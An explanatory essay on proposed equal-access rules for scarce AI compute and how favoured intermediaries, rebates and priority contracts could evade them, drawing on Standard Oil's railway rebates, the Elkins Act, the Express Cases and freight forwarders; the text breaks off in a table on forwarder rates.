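# Equal access to AI computing power, and how favoured intermediaries get around it

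## What equal access to computing power means, and where an intermediary comes in

Equal access to computing power is a proposed rule that would require whoever controls a scarce supply of AI chips to serve comparable customers on comparable terms. Congress wrote a version of this rule into American railway law in 1887, then extended that law to oil pipelines in 1906 and to telegraph and telephone companies in 1910, as Reid (2024) recounts in *Uncommon Carriage*. Owners of such facilities still found ways to favour one customer, many of them without changing the published price. Railways, for instance, secretly returned money to Standard Oil. In other cases, the owner sold to everyone on equal terms, but one of the buyers was a middleman who passed the benefit on to a chosen customer.

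Computing power, or compute, here means the use of the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models. Most of the argument concerns frontier compute, which means the large clusters of the newest chips needed to train or run the leading models.

### How compute reaches a developer

Some AI developers buy their own chips, but developers often rent computing power instead. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), they rent because advanced models need data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips, the upfront cost is very large, and big sites do the work more cheaply than small ones.

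AI computing power reaches its users through a chain of companies. Nvidia, the dominant chip designer, sells chips to cloud companies, directly or through dealers. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Their cloud units held 28, 21 and 14 per cent of the world market in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures in CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. Smaller firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius, known as neoclouds, mainly rent out AI chips. Both groups rent capacity to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to their models to businesses and the public. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) divides this chain into four layers: chips, cloud, models and applications.

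Actual dealings don't always follow the stack. Google rents out its own chips alongside Nvidia's, and Microsoft has designed an AI processor, yet both already run Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). CoreWeave's customers have included Google's parent company and Microsoft, which are cloud companies themselves, so computing power can pass through two cloud companies before it reaches a developer. Some capacity never reaches the open market. Oracle and OpenAI, for example, invested in Stargate, a data-centre venture that was to serve OpenAI alone.

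An intermediary is any firm between the owner of a facility and its final users. CoreWeave and Microsoft are intermediaries when they rent out Nvidia's chips. Most intermediaries do ordinary, useful work. The problem is the favoured intermediary, one that the owner selects, owns, finances or directs, and through which chosen customers get better terms.

### Who decides when chips run short

AI chips are scarce, so price alone does not settle who gets them. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts on 17 November 2026 that demand still exceeded supply, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. During a shortage, a supplier has to decide who receives chips, how many and when. This decision, called allocation, can matter far more than the price. Chinese technology companies have ordered about 6 million of one Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 5500, at more than $11,000 apiece. They expect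 to receive some tens of thousands in the next four months, or about 1 per cent of the order, according to The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*.

Companies at each level of the supply chain choose whom to supply. Nvidia chooses among clouds, a cloud chooses among developers, and a developer with more demand than it can meet chooses among its own customers. A firm near the top can also influence whom its customers supply. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reported that Nvidia has told its cloud partners that at least 51 per cent of their services must go to non-Chinese firms. Nvidia reportedly gave the instruction by word of mouth and has neither confirmed nor denied it. Nvidia can also exert influence through finance, because some neoclouds cannot buy its equipment without its backing. Mint's *Nvidia’s ‘selective’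 funding* reported that Kress said the company would be "disciplined and selective" in giving it. The hyperscalers are in a stronger position, especially those with their own chips.

### The duty to serve and the duty to treat customers alike

Ramzanali separates two obligations that are easy to confuse. The duty to serve requires the owner of a facility to do business with anyone who asks. The nondiscrimination duty requires the owner to give similarly situated customers the same access, price and quality of service. Customers are similarly situated when no difference between their requests, such as in cost, volume or risk, justifies different terms.

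A duty to serve and a duty not to discriminate are each weak alone. A cloud provider that only had to serve everyone could charge an unwelcome developer ten times what others pay for the same chips, or supply them three years late. A provider that only had to avoid discriminating among outside developers could refuse them all and keep its chips for its own models, because it would be treating the outsiders alike.

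The duty to serve is harder to apply when computing power is scarce. If two developers each want all of the same cluster, its owner cannot serve both in full and must decide how to divide it. New York's telegraph law of 1848 required companies to send messages in the order they received them, although newspapers could arrange for news of general interest to go ahead of other messages. A similar queue for chips would favour whoever could afford to order earliest, while dividing chips in proportion to orders would encourage customers to order more than they need. Neither method is obviously fair, but if lawmakers choose none, the supplier can still decide customer by customer, which is roughly the situation the rule was meant to end.

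In law, a common carrier is a business that offers carriage to the public and must serve all comers on reasonable terms. Declaring clouds common carriers would not help much, because someone would still have to write the rule for compute. Reid argues that the term has no single settled meaning, since American statutes have named different industries as carriers and attached different rules to each.

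### Legitimate reasons for different terms

Equal access has always allowed some differences in terms. The railway law of 1887 forbade only "undue or unreasonable" preference, and in 1892 the Supreme Court confirmed that a railway could keep separate wholesale and retail classes and give discounts for distance. Courts and regulators later applied a three-step test to telephone companies, which Reid sets out. A company discriminated unlawfully if it sold two customers like services, gave them different terms, and failed to show that the difference was reasonable. The test has allowed many differences, including customised packages for particular customers. That could matter for compute, because a cloud provider can bundle chips with storage, networking and support until no two contracts look alike.

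Four reasons for giving customers different terms seem legitimate in principle. The clearest is cost, because a developer that rents one large block of chips for a year is cheaper to serve than a hundred customers who rent by the hour.

A cloud provider may also base its terms on volume. It may grant a committed-spend discount, which is a lower price in return for a promise to spend a set sum over a period, or ask for a take-or-pay commitment, under which the customer pays for its capacity whether or not it uses it. Such promises are valuable to the seller because they reduce some of its risk of having idle chips. But Ramzanali objects that hyperscalers grant these discounts privately, so customers cannot compare what they pay. A seller can also set the threshold for a discount so high that only one customer will reach it.

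Kress said that many neoclouds and leading AI developers were growing faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit could support. A supplier that builds capacity for such a customer can reasonably ask for a deposit, but outsiders will find it hard to tell when the deposit is excessive. Tom's Hardware reported a proposal that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, pay 30 to 50 per cent more upfront than a non-Chinese firm would. The difference could reflect credit risk, legal risk or a weak bargaining position.

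Security can justify refusing a customer altogether. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required certain overseas data centres to get a licence before providing significant capacity on advanced US chips to Chinese companies. This justification, too, can be stretched. Chip sellers reportedly told neoclouds to drop Chinese customers entirely or lose their supply. Singh notes in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* that this demand goes further than the rule.

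A fair test for all four is whether another customer with the same cost, volume, credit and risk could have had the same terms by asking.

### Four ways round the rule, with numbers

In this invented example, a supplier has 10 million chip-hours to sell over three months. A chip-hour is the use of one chip for one hour, so this is about 4,600 chips running day and night. The supplier posts a price of $3.00 per chip-hour, open to everyone. Two developers, Alder and Birch, are alike in size, credit and needs, and each wants to buy all 10 million. An even split would give each of them 5 million chip-hours for $15 million, but the supplier wants to favour Alder.

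The supplier can pay a rebate, which is money or other value returned to a customer after it has paid the posted price. Alder pays the posted price of $15 million, and after the quarter ends the supplier sends back $3 million. Alder has then paid $12 million, or $2.40 per chip-hour, while Birch has paid $3.00. Credits towards future computing have the same effect as cash if Alder would have bought that computing anyway.

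The supplier can pay for a nominal service. Alder again pays $15 million, and the supplier hires Alder to "evaluate" its new chips for a fee of $3 million. Alder was going to run its models on those chips anyway, so the evaluation adds no expense and Alder's real price is again $2.40. A partly genuine service is harder to judge. If the evaluation were worth $1 million to the supplier, the hidden discount would be $2 million and the real price $2.60, but anyone trying to prove the discount would have to estimate what the work was worth.

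Alder can sign a private contract for priority, without a discount. The contract gives Alder first claim on whatever capacity the supplier has. Alder takes all 10 million chip-hours at $3.00 and pays $30 million. Birch sees the same $3.00 on the price list but learns that nothing is available. Suppose Birch can rent elsewhere at $4.80, which is 60 per cent more. (Observer reported that rental rates for one recent Nvidia chip, the B300, had risen by more than 60 per cent since its introduction.) Birch's 5 million chip-hours then cost $24 million instead of $15 million. The extra $9 million is three times what the rebate was worth to Alder. If no other supplier has chips either, Birch has to wait.

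The supplier can also use a favoured intermediary. It sells all 10 million chip-hours to Cedar, a neocloud in which it owns a stake, at the posted price of $3.00 each. Cedar pays $30 million, then rents half the capacity to Alder at $2.40, for $12 million, and half to Birch at $3.60, for $18 million. Leaving aside its running costs, Cedar has its $30 million back. Birch pays the higher price because the supplier has nothing left to sell at $3.00, so it has in effect paid for Alder's discount. Cedar could instead rent everything to Alder at $3.00. It would earn nothing, but the supplier could make up for that with a cheap loan or a guarantee. In both versions, the supplier has charged its posted price to a buyer who asked for chips, and a rule that covers only the supplier does not apply to Cedar's prices.

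An inspector who checked only the posted prices and the supplier's invoices would find $3.00 throughout and no violation. To find the rebate, the inspector would need records of payments and credits from the supplier to its customers. The fee for Alder's evaluation would be among the supplier's purchases, probably under research, where someone checking sales would have no reason to look. To discover the priority contract, the inspector would have to read it or compare a record of who asked for chips and when with a record of who got them. To find Cedar's favours, the inspector would need Cedar's contracts with Alder and Birch, as well as records of every loan, guarantee and shareholding that ties Cedar to the supplier.

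Some of this evidence should already exist. Heim and colleagues, writing about safety oversight rather than fair dealing, note that cloud providers hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. An inspector could probably use these to work out how much compute each customer received, but they would be much less useful for showing why. Heim and colleagues also foresee that an AI company could avoid any rule aimed at providers by classing its computing as internal use. Ramzanali's draft bill on cloud neutrality would not cover fully private clouds.

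### Why it matters who gets the chips

A discount of 60 cents on $3.00 takes 20 per cent off what may be a developer's largest bill, and the economics of the business can magnify that advantage. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that training a leading model costs a great deal and serving one more user costs very little, so the producer with the most users has the lowest average cost. They see a tendency towards natural monopoly at the frontier and large advantages for the first firm to arrive. A developer with cheaper chips can charge less, attract more users and spread its training costs over them. One that gets its chips six months sooner may be selling a better model before its rival has finished training. Vipra and Korinek also worry that a firm dominant in models could extend its power into the businesses built on them.

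Allocation can also determine which developers are able to compete. A developer that overpays for computing power can still train a model if its investors are patient, but one without a large enough cluster cannot train a leading model. Drawing on an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (one of the two American antitrust authorities), Ramzanali reports that one hyperscaler gave a large AI partner priority over a start-up for scarce chips.

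However, an equal split can waste scarce chips, because two developers with half a cluster each may both fail to build what either could have built with the whole. Wider access may also make AI less safe. Vipra and Korinek note that competitive pressure could push producers to release models sooner and spend less on safety research, while a concentrated market might leave them freer to take care. These seem to be reasons to let someone concentrate compute, but much weaker reasons to let a supplier choose privately who that is. Vipra and Korinek want regulators to secure equal access rights, though for users of leading models, who are one step further down the supply chain than users of chips.

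### The law in December 2026

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general rule requiring sellers of AI compute to give customers equal access, though other countries' laws may differ. American courts used to require neutrality in some antitrust cases, but Ramzanali finds that they have disfavoured such requirements in recent decades. The new export rule restricts whom a seller may serve but does not require it to serve anyone. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and have promised to investigate AI companies and chip sales, but that it is unclear what form any AI legislation will take.

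The European Union is closer to acting. On 30 November CNA reported that the European Commission was about to name the cloud units of Amazon and Microsoft as "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act, a law on the conduct of very large technology companies. The decision was not yet final, but if it goes through, the two companies will have six months to comply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*. The act already limits self-preferencing, in which a company favours its own products, and requires gatekeepers to let customers move their data and connect rival services. The limits on self-preferencing would not obviously stop a cloud from favouring Alder over Birch if it owned neither. The two unnamed people behind the report said the two clouds will also have to meet new conditions, but would not give details.

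## Standard Oil and the railway rebates, 1872 to 1911

John D. Rockefeller's refining company, Standard Oil, received rebates from railways from 1868 onwards. Rebates were common. Standard Oil's lawyers later argued that the railways' published rates were "merely nominal" and that nobody paid them in full, which Crane (2012), in *Were Standard Oil's Railroad Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?*, accepts as fact. But a plan of 1872 was unusual, because the railways would also have paid Rockefeller and his partners for every barrel that their competitors shipped.

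The main oil-carrying railways planned to use the South Improvement Company, a Pennsylvania corporation, to favour one large refiner in each of four refining centres. Standard was the refiner in Cleveland. The company was an intermediary as well as a customer, because the railways would deal with it alone and its members would get the benefit.

### The contract of 1872

The company signed a contract with the Pennsylvania Railroad on 18 January 1872. The House of Representatives' 1888 *Proceedings in Relation to Trusts* reprints the contract in full. The heads of the Erie and New York Central railways signed soon afterwards, according to the journalist Ida Tarbell's history of Standard Oil, which PageTutor reproduces.

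The contract set a posted rate, called the gross rate, of $2.56 for a barrel of crude oil going from the Pennsylvania oilfields to New York. The railway gave the South Improvement Company a rebate of $1.06 on each barrel it shipped, so the company paid $1.50. Any other shipper paid the full $2.56, and the railway owed $1.06 of that to the South Improvement Company too. This second payment was a drawback, a payment to one shipper on goods that another shipper sends.

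Suppose that in one week the company sent 10,000 barrels to New York and outsiders sent 5,000. After its rebate, the company would owe $15,000 in freight. It would then collect $5,300 in drawbacks on the outsiders' oil, cutting its bill to $9,700, or 97 cents a barrel. The outsiders would pay $12,800, or $2.56 a barrel. The railway would keep $22,500, which is $1.50 for every barrel regardless of who sent it.

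The company's freight became cheaper as its competitors shipped more. If they had sent as much oil as the company did, its freight cost would have fallen to 44 cents a barrel. If they had sent twice as much, the railway would have owed the company 62 cents for each barrel the company shipped.

Cleveland refiners faced the same problem on two journeys, because they brought crude oil in and sent refined oil out. An outsider there would have paid 80 cents a barrel to bring in the crude and $2.00 to send the refined oil to New York, for a total of $2.80, ignoring the oil lost in refining. A member would have paid $1.90, and the company would have collected 90 cents on the outsider's oil.

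Other clauses protected this advantage. The railway promised to charge outsiders no less than the posted rate. If it gave an outsider a discount under any pretext, it had to cut the company's rate by the same amount, on all the company's oil, for as long as the discount lasted. A discount of 10 cents a barrel to one small refiner could therefore cost the railway 10 cents on each of thousands of other barrels. The railway also agreed to send the company daily copies of the waybills for all the oil on its lines. These showed the sender, recipient, quantity and freight charge for each shipment, so the company would have had a running record of its competitors' business.

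The contract included a form of equal access. It allowed, but did not require, the railway to give the same rebates to any other shipper who supplied as much traffic and had equal works and facilities. Few refiners, if any, could have met that condition. The clause did not mention drawbacks.

The scheme collapsed within weeks. The Observatory's *The Oil War of 1872*, a chapter of Tarbell's history, records that oil producers stopped supplying the company's members, Congress investigated, and the railways revoked the contracts. The railways made a new agreement with the producers on 25 March. The Observatory's *Laying the Foundations of a Trust*, a later chapter, reports that rebates returned soon afterwards.

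No oil ever travelled under the South Improvement contract, as Standard's lawyers later pointed out, but the contract probably helped Standard take over refining in Cleveland. The government alleged that in 1871 and 1872 Standard acquired all but three or four of the city's 35 to 40 refineries. Standard replied that some of these purchases came before the contract was signed, but Crane notes that the parties had settled its terms by late 1871 and that word had got out. Rockefeller used the coming rebates and drawbacks to persuade other refiners to sell, which only required them to believe that the contract would take effect.

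### The Interstate Commerce Act and its weaknesses

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 addressed favouritism in three sections. Section 2 forbade a railway to charge customers different amounts for a like service under substantially similar circumstances. Section 3 prohibited undue or unreasonable preference for any person, company or place. Section 6 required a railway to post its tariffs, or schedules of rates, in two conspicuous places at every station and to file copies with the new Interstate Commerce Commission. It also barred the railway from charging more or less than the published rate.

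A former railway official named Wicker explained to a Senate committee why railways gave secret discounts. If a competing line began to draw away grain from an Iowa town with five or six dealers, he could cut the rate for all of them, but the news would soon spread and spoil the plan. He said it was better to pick "one good, smart, live man" and secretly take three or four cents per hundred pounds off his rate. That dealer could then outbid the others, and the railway would get the grain. Judge Baker quoted this testimony in a concurring opinion published with that of Grosscup (1908) in *Standard Oil Co. of Indiana v. United States*.

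Wicker favoured one dealer because a secret discount to one customer was more useful than an open discount to all. He had no stake in that dealer, so a ban on favouring affiliates would not have covered this practice.

Secret rebates continued after 1887, partly because they were hard to prove. The criminal penalties fell on railway officers, and often only the officer who had granted a rebate could prove it. If he testified, he could no longer be prosecuted. The railway itself escaped criminal punishment, and the shipper who took the money generally did too. Prosecutors also had to show that the railway had treated other shippers worse. Two court decisions in 1897 then took away much of the Commission's power, according to vLex's *Elkins Act 32 Stat. 847 (1903)*.

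### What the Elkins Act added

The Elkins Act of 1903 made it a crime to solicit or accept a rebate as well as to offer or grant one. It also made railway companies themselves liable, and it covered any "device" that brought the real price below the published rate. A prosecutor no longer needed to find another shipper who had paid more, because the published rate was now the standard. Congress removed imprisonment as a penalty but raised the maximum fine to $20,000, four times the old limit.

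The railways had sponsored the bill. Rebates cost them money, and a legal ban gave them a reason to refuse their largest customers' demands. The ban also suited any railways that had agreed to keep their rates up, because secret price cuts are one of the main ways such agreements break down. vLex notes that the Act outlawed every departure from the published rate, including a general reduction. A railway could still publish a lower rate, but its competitors would then see it. The rule that protected small shippers from favouritism could therefore also limit competition between railways.

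Secret rates continued after this law too. The Bureau of Corporations, a federal office that investigated large companies, reported in 1906 that Standard was still benefiting from them. President Theodore Roosevelt told Congress that the benefit came to at least $750,000 a year.

### The Standard Oil of Indiana case

The best-known prosecution under the Elkins Act concerned oil that Standard's Indiana subsidiary sent from its refinery at Whiting, near Chicago, to the St Louis area. The Chicago & Alton Railway charged 6 cents per hundred pounds to East St Louis, but the government said the lawful rate, filed with the Commission, was 18 cents. For shipments to St Louis itself, the figures were 7½ and 19½ cents.

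Landis (1907), in *United States v. Standard Oil Co*, describes how the railway hid the lower rate of 6 cents. The rate appeared only on a "special billing order" that the railway had not filed with the Commission or sent to the agents who quoted rates to the public, so a shipper who asked at the counter would not have learned of it. The railway collected payment at this rate through its auditor's office, while ordinary shippers paid at the station or freight office.

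Standard argued that it had a natural right to make a private contract with a railway. Landis, the trial judge, replied that the law let railways take private land because they served the public, so they had to use it for all of the public. Standard also said that nobody had been hurt, since no one else was shipping oil. Landis answered that no one else could enter the business while Standard paid a third of what a competitor would have to pay. The older test, based on how the railway treated other shippers, would have been hard to apply in such a case.

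The indictment had 1,903 counts, one for each carload of oil. The court withdrew 441 of them, and the jury convicted Standard on the remaining 1,462. Landis imposed the maximum fine of $20,000 on each, for a total of $29,240,000, more than 200 times what Standard had saved. The cars held between 30,000 and 80,000 pounds, so a discount of 12 cents per hundred pounds saved $36 to $96 a car, or at most about $140,000 on the 1,462 carloads.

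An appeal court reversed the judgment on 22 July 1908. One of its three reasons was that the jury should have been free to consider whether Standard actually knew the lawful rate. Landis had told the jurors it was enough to convict if an honest and diligent inquiry would have revealed the rate. Grosscup showed how hard such an inquiry might have been. The tariff sheet did not mention petroleum but referred the reader to an Illinois classification, which put petroleum in the fifth class. The reader then had to return to the sheet to find the fifth-class rate, 18 cents. The classification the government used was also almost four months newer than the sheet. Standard's traffic manager testified that a railway clerk had told him the 6-cent rate was on file.

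The appeal court also refused to count each carload as a separate offence. It held that a shipper committed the offence when it completed a transaction at the unlawful rate. Standard had settled its bills on 36 days, so if each settlement was one offence, the largest possible fine was $720,000.

Finally, the court held that Landis had punished the wrong company. The Indiana subsidiary had capital of $1 million, but Landis had called its parent, Standard Oil of New Jersey, "the real defendant" and based the fine on the parent's profits. Grosscup accepted that a corporation that broke the law through another should not escape punishment, but said that the government had to charge and try it first. The retrial in 1909 ended in an acquittal, so the government never collected the fine.

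The ruling on knowledge left a gap, because a railway had to know its own tariff but a shipper could defend itself by showing that the tariff was confusing. A published price gives little protection if customers cannot work out what it is. Baker answered that a shipper who deliberately ignored signs of a secret discount should still be guilty. This narrows the gap, but prosecutors must then prove what a traffic manager was thinking.

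### Did the rebates pay for cheaper carriage?

In May 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard, which split into about 34 parts (Cato Institute, *Reappraising Standard Oil*). The government had made the rebates central to its case. But if the railways had only passed on what they saved by carrying Standard's oil, it is hard to see what was wrong with the rebates.

Klein (2012), in *The “Hub-and-Spoke” Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly*, summarises a recent defence of this kind by the economists Michael Reksulak and William Shughart. They argue that large shipments were cheaper to carry and that the railways shared the savings with Standard through normal competition. Ambrose Winston made the same argument in 1908, before the break-up, using the example of the Lake Shore Railroad, which wanted Standard to guarantee 60 carloads of oil a day. With that much traffic,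 the railway could run whole trains of oil cars instead of mixing them with other freight, which it said would cut the round trip from Cleveland to New York from 30 days to 10.

A railway that sends out 60 cars a day needs 1,800 cars if each is away for 30 days, but only 600 if each is away for 10. Winston put the necessary investment at $900,000 in the first case and $300,000 in the second, which works out at $500 a car. Standard also took on work and risk that railways normally bore by loading and unloading oil, accepting liability for fires and supplying some of its own tank cars.

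Crane agrees that these savings were real and could justify part of the rebates, but objects that none of Standard's defenders has shown that the rebates were in proportion to the savings. As a rough calculation, if money cost the Lake Shore 10 per cent a year, an investment smaller by $600,000 would save it $60,000 annually, or about $2.70 for each of 21,900 carloads. A rebate of 50 cents a barrel, the amount in the 1872 contract for refined oil from Cleveland to New York, would exceed this saving once a car carried six barrels. The calculation leaves out repairs and the work that Standard took over, so it does not settle whether the rebates were proportionate, but those items would have to be large to make up the difference.

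There are other reasons to doubt the cost argument. Standard could claim credit for organising the traffic, but it did not have enough oil to fill 60 cars a day and had to combine its shipments with those of other Cleveland refiners. Its lawyers also made little use of the cost argument in court, where it would have been valuable. They said instead that competitors had been offered the same deals, which would help to disprove favouritism but would also suggest that Standard was not exceptionally cheap to serve.

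### Was Standard policing a railway cartel?

Granitz and Klein (1996) argue instead, in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, that the railways had formed a cartel, meaning an agreement not to compete, and that Standard enforced it. The 1872 contract is evidence that this was at least the intention. It gave the Pennsylvania 45 per cent of the oil traffic to the Atlantic coast and the Erie and New York Central 27½ per cent each. The South Improvement Company was to act as the "evener", directing its shipments to maintain these shares.

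If the three railways carried 100,000 barrels a week, the Erie's share would be 27,500. If the Erie secretly cut its rate for outsiders and won another 5,000 barrels, the evener could move 5,000 of its own barrels from the Erie to the other two lines. The Erie would again carry 27,500 barrels but earn less on the 5,000 it had won, so it would have little reason to cut its rate again. An evener could do this only if it controlled a great deal of oil, which would explain why the railways helped one group of refiners to grow.

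On this account, the rebates were Standard's share of the cartel's profits. Granitz and Klein add that the railways kept new refiners out by charging them high rates, and that Standard lost its power over oil prices whenever the railway cartel broke down. This suggests that Standard's power depended on the cartel rather than on efficient refineries, which would have stayed efficient after the cartel collapsed. They also note that Rockefeller worked to stop the railways from giving discounts to independent refiners, which he would not have needed to do if his advantage came from lower costs alone.

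One difficulty for the cartel theory is that a large customer normally wants its suppliers to compete, and suppliers normally do not want one customer to become dominant. Crane argues that each side could tolerate the other's power in return for a share of the gains. Rockefeller testified that keeping to the railways' shares often meant sending oil to Philadelphia when he would have preferred New York. This suggests that evening was a real service and a burden on Standard Oil, but it served the cartel and did not make oil cheaper to carry.

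Priest (2012), in *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly*, calls the Granitz and Klein account the dominant theory but thinks Standard's success is still not well understood. His subtitle, *Dominance Against Competing Cartels*, suggests that Standard gained from rivalry between cartels rather than policing a single cartel for the railways. *The Uncertain Welfare Effects of Railroad Competition and Railroad Regulation, 1870-1900* (Priest, 2016) gives some reason to take this seriously, since it discusses earlier research that detected and measured cheating on the prices set by eastern railway cartels. Some rebates may therefore have been ordinary, though secret, competition for a large customer, much as Wicker described.

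Each of these explanations can be partly true, and they may fit different years. Crane concludes that cost explains some of the payments and that something else, probably less innocent, explains the rest. That seems right for the rebates, where nobody has the figures to separate the two, but the drawbacks are a clearer case.

### Why a drawback is harder to defend

A railway pays a rebate to the shipper whose oil it is carrying, and that shipper has a fair claim to a lower rate if its oil is cheaper to carry. A drawback is a payment to a favoured company on oil shipped by a competitor, though the favoured company may have had nothing to do with the shipment. The competitor cannot overcome this disadvantage by becoming more efficient, because the favoured company collects more whenever the competitor ships more.

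Reksulak and Shughart offer an explanation for why railways would pay Rockefeller on his competitors' oil (Econlib 2013). They argue that Standard shipped so much oil that it lowered the railways' average cost of carrying everyone's, and that the drawbacks gave Standard a share of the gain. They add that competitors would have found a drawback harder to discover than a rebate, and so harder to use when bargaining with another railway. Crane objects that Standard received rebates and drawbacks before it had enough oil of its own to produce such savings. Standard did have enough after 1872, but it had acquired much of that volume by using the promised drawbacks to buy out its competitors.

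Drawbacks continued after the South Improvement Company. The Observatory's *The War on the Rebate*, another chapter of Tarbell's history, describes a later case over oil shipped by George Rice, an independent refiner, as evidence that Standard was still taking them. Standard's lawyers admitted to some payments on competitors' oil but said they were storage fees. The New York Central had no oil terminals, so it paid to use Standard's.

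Crane finds this plausible for part of the payment. The railway gave Standard 18 cents for each barrel of independent oil that passed through its warehouses, which could well have been the cost of handling it. But the railway also paid Standard a further 10 per cent of the freight charge, supposedly for the use of its land and equipment. Because freight charges depend on distance, oil that travelled 400 miles and spent one day in the warehouse would earn Standard more than oil that travelled 300 miles and spent two days there, even though the second shipment used the warehouse for longer.

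The railway calculated the 10 per cent from the rate it charged Standard on the same route, apparently before any rebate, rather than from what the independent refiner paid. If that rate was $2.00 and the railway secretly let an independent ship for $1.50, it still owed Standard 20 cents, on top of the 18 cents for handling. Under this rule, which a genuine storage fee would not have required, the railway would have borne the whole cost of any discount and so had a reason not to offer one.

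## Express companies, freight forwarders and the right to resell, 1886 to 1976

Standard Oil wanted cheap transport for its own oil. Other companies bought transport to resell it, which raised a different legal question: must the owner of a facility treat all intermediaries equally, or may it favour one? The Supreme Court let railways choose among express companies in 1886, but in 1911 it stopped them from turning away freight forwarders. In 1976 a regulator gave telephone customers a right to resell, partly in the hope of discouraging favouritism.

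### What express companies did

An express company provided fast transport for small, valuable or perishable things such as cash, jewels, legal papers, oysters and live animals. Its own messenger rode on the train to guard them. The company delivered to the recipient in person and took responsibility for the whole journey, even when a parcel crossed several railways. The business began in about 1839, when William Harnden advertised a daily service between Boston and New York. He paid a steamboat company $250 a month for space for one wooden crate, five feet wide and high and six feet long.

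Later companies rented space on passenger trains. The Supreme Court's opinion in the *Express Cases* (1886) describes several of their contracts. In 1872 the Adams Express Company rented half the baggage car on each main-line passenger train of a Missouri railway. It paid $125 a day for an average of up to 10,000 pounds of freight, or $1.25 per hundred pounds if it used the full allowance. The railway promised not to let anyone else run an express business on its passenger trains on better terms. After the first year, either side could end the contract with 30 days' notice.

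### The Express Cases

In 1880 three railways in Missouri, Arkansas and Kansas gave such notice to Adams and to its counterpart in the South, the Southern Express Company. The railways meant to run the express business themselves or have someone run it for them. Two of them said they would still carry the express companies' parcels as they carried anyone else's, but would not reserve space or let messengers ride with the goods. Those terms would have left the express companies with little to sell. Adams and Southern sued, and the lower courts ordered the railways to give them the same facilities, on the same trains, as the railways gave themselves or any other express company.

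The Supreme Court reversed those orders on 1 March 1886. Chief Justice Waite held that a railway had to provide the public with reasonable express service but could choose how to do it. If the public got good service, he wrote, "it is a matter of no importance who serves them". The railway did not owe every express company equal facilities unless a statute required it.

Waite relied partly on the limited space in a passenger train. Passengers and their luggage came first, an express messenger needed exclusive control of part of a car, and on important lines one company could at times fill all the available room. Dividing that room among several companies might delay everyone's parcels. The worry was reasonable, but there was little evidence for it. Adams alleged that pairs of express companies had shared some lines without trouble and had earned the railways more money. Waite also recorded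 that since the lower courts first intervened about five years earlier, Adams and Southern had been working these lines alongside the railways' own express service or another express company. He mentioned no resulting delays.

Waite also relied on custom. Railways had always admitted express companies by special contract, and usually only one at a time, so no railway had offered to be "a common carrier of common carriers". But the express companies had helped to create this custom. More than thirty years earlier, the three largest had divided the country's railways among themselves, and none had since entered another's territory. Waite took this as a sign that they knew sharing a line was inconvenient, but an agreement to avoid competition would have produced the same pattern.

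Waite's last reason was that only a legislature could authorise what the lower courts had done. They had set the terms of payment and capped the price at 50 per cent above the ordinary freight rate, which he thought amounted to writing a contract for the parties. Maine and New Hampshire already had laws requiring equal facilities for express companies.

Justice Miller, who had heard the cases in the lower court, dissented. He would have made railways serve, on equal terms, everyone "actually and usually engaged in the express business", and would have dealt with overcrowding if it happened. He proposed that the parties keep to their old rates for the time being, with the express company posting a bond and a court correcting the amount later. This answers much of Waite's objection about prices, but it does not explain how to divide half a baggage car among three companies that each want all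 of it. Justice Field also dissented, though he thought the lower courts' orders went too far.

### Equal service through one chosen gateway

After this ruling, a railway could treat every member of the public alike and still decide who would be in the express business. A merchant in Sedalia, Missouri, who paid the same price as every other merchant for the same service would have no grounds to complain of discrimination. A rival express company could ship parcels as an ordinary customer, but it could not put a messenger on the train, because it had no right to equal treatment as an intermediary.

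Even equal prices could be high. Under its contract with the Missouri, Kansas and Texas Railway, Adams had to charge its customers at least one and a half times the railway's first-class freight rate. If that rate was $1.00 per hundred pounds, Adams could not charge less than $1.50, however little the work cost. This protected the railway's own freight business. Adams was the only express company on the line, so no competitor could offer merchants a lower price.

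Miller warned that the decision left the express business "wholly at the mercy of the railroad companies". Waite had said that a suit by the public over having no express service at all would raise different questions. This gives customers some protection, but it gives none to a competing intermediary if the railway is willing to serve that intermediary's customers some other way.

### How a forwarder passes on a bulk rate

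In 1887 Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act, and its ban on charging different amounts for a like service gave intermediaries a new argument. The Interstate Commerce Commission did not let railways charge wholesale shippers less for their total volume. It did allow a lower rate for a full carload, because one car from one sender to one recipient cost less to handle than a car of mixed packages. The difference matters because small companies can fill a car together, while only a large company can earn a discount for its total volume.

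Freight forwarders made a business of collecting small shipments from several owners, sending them as one carload in the forwarder's own name, and having someone distribute them at the other end. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Delaware, Lackawanna & Western Railroad Company* (1911) repeats an example from the Commission's chairman, Knapp. A furniture dealer in Michigan and another in Illinois could each send goods to Chicago at the higher rate for small lots. From there the goods could travel together to Boston at the carload rate, then separately to Maine and Massachusetts.

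In a hypothetical example, a railway charges 80 cents per hundred pounds for small lots and 50 cents per hundred pounds for carloads, with each carload billed as at least 30,000 pounds. Ten shippers each have 3,000 pounds to send.

| | Rate per hundred pounds | Each shipper pays | Railway receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate shipments | 80 cents | $24.00 | $240 |
| One carload through a forwarder | 50 cents to the railway, 65 cents to the forwarder | $19.50 | $150 |

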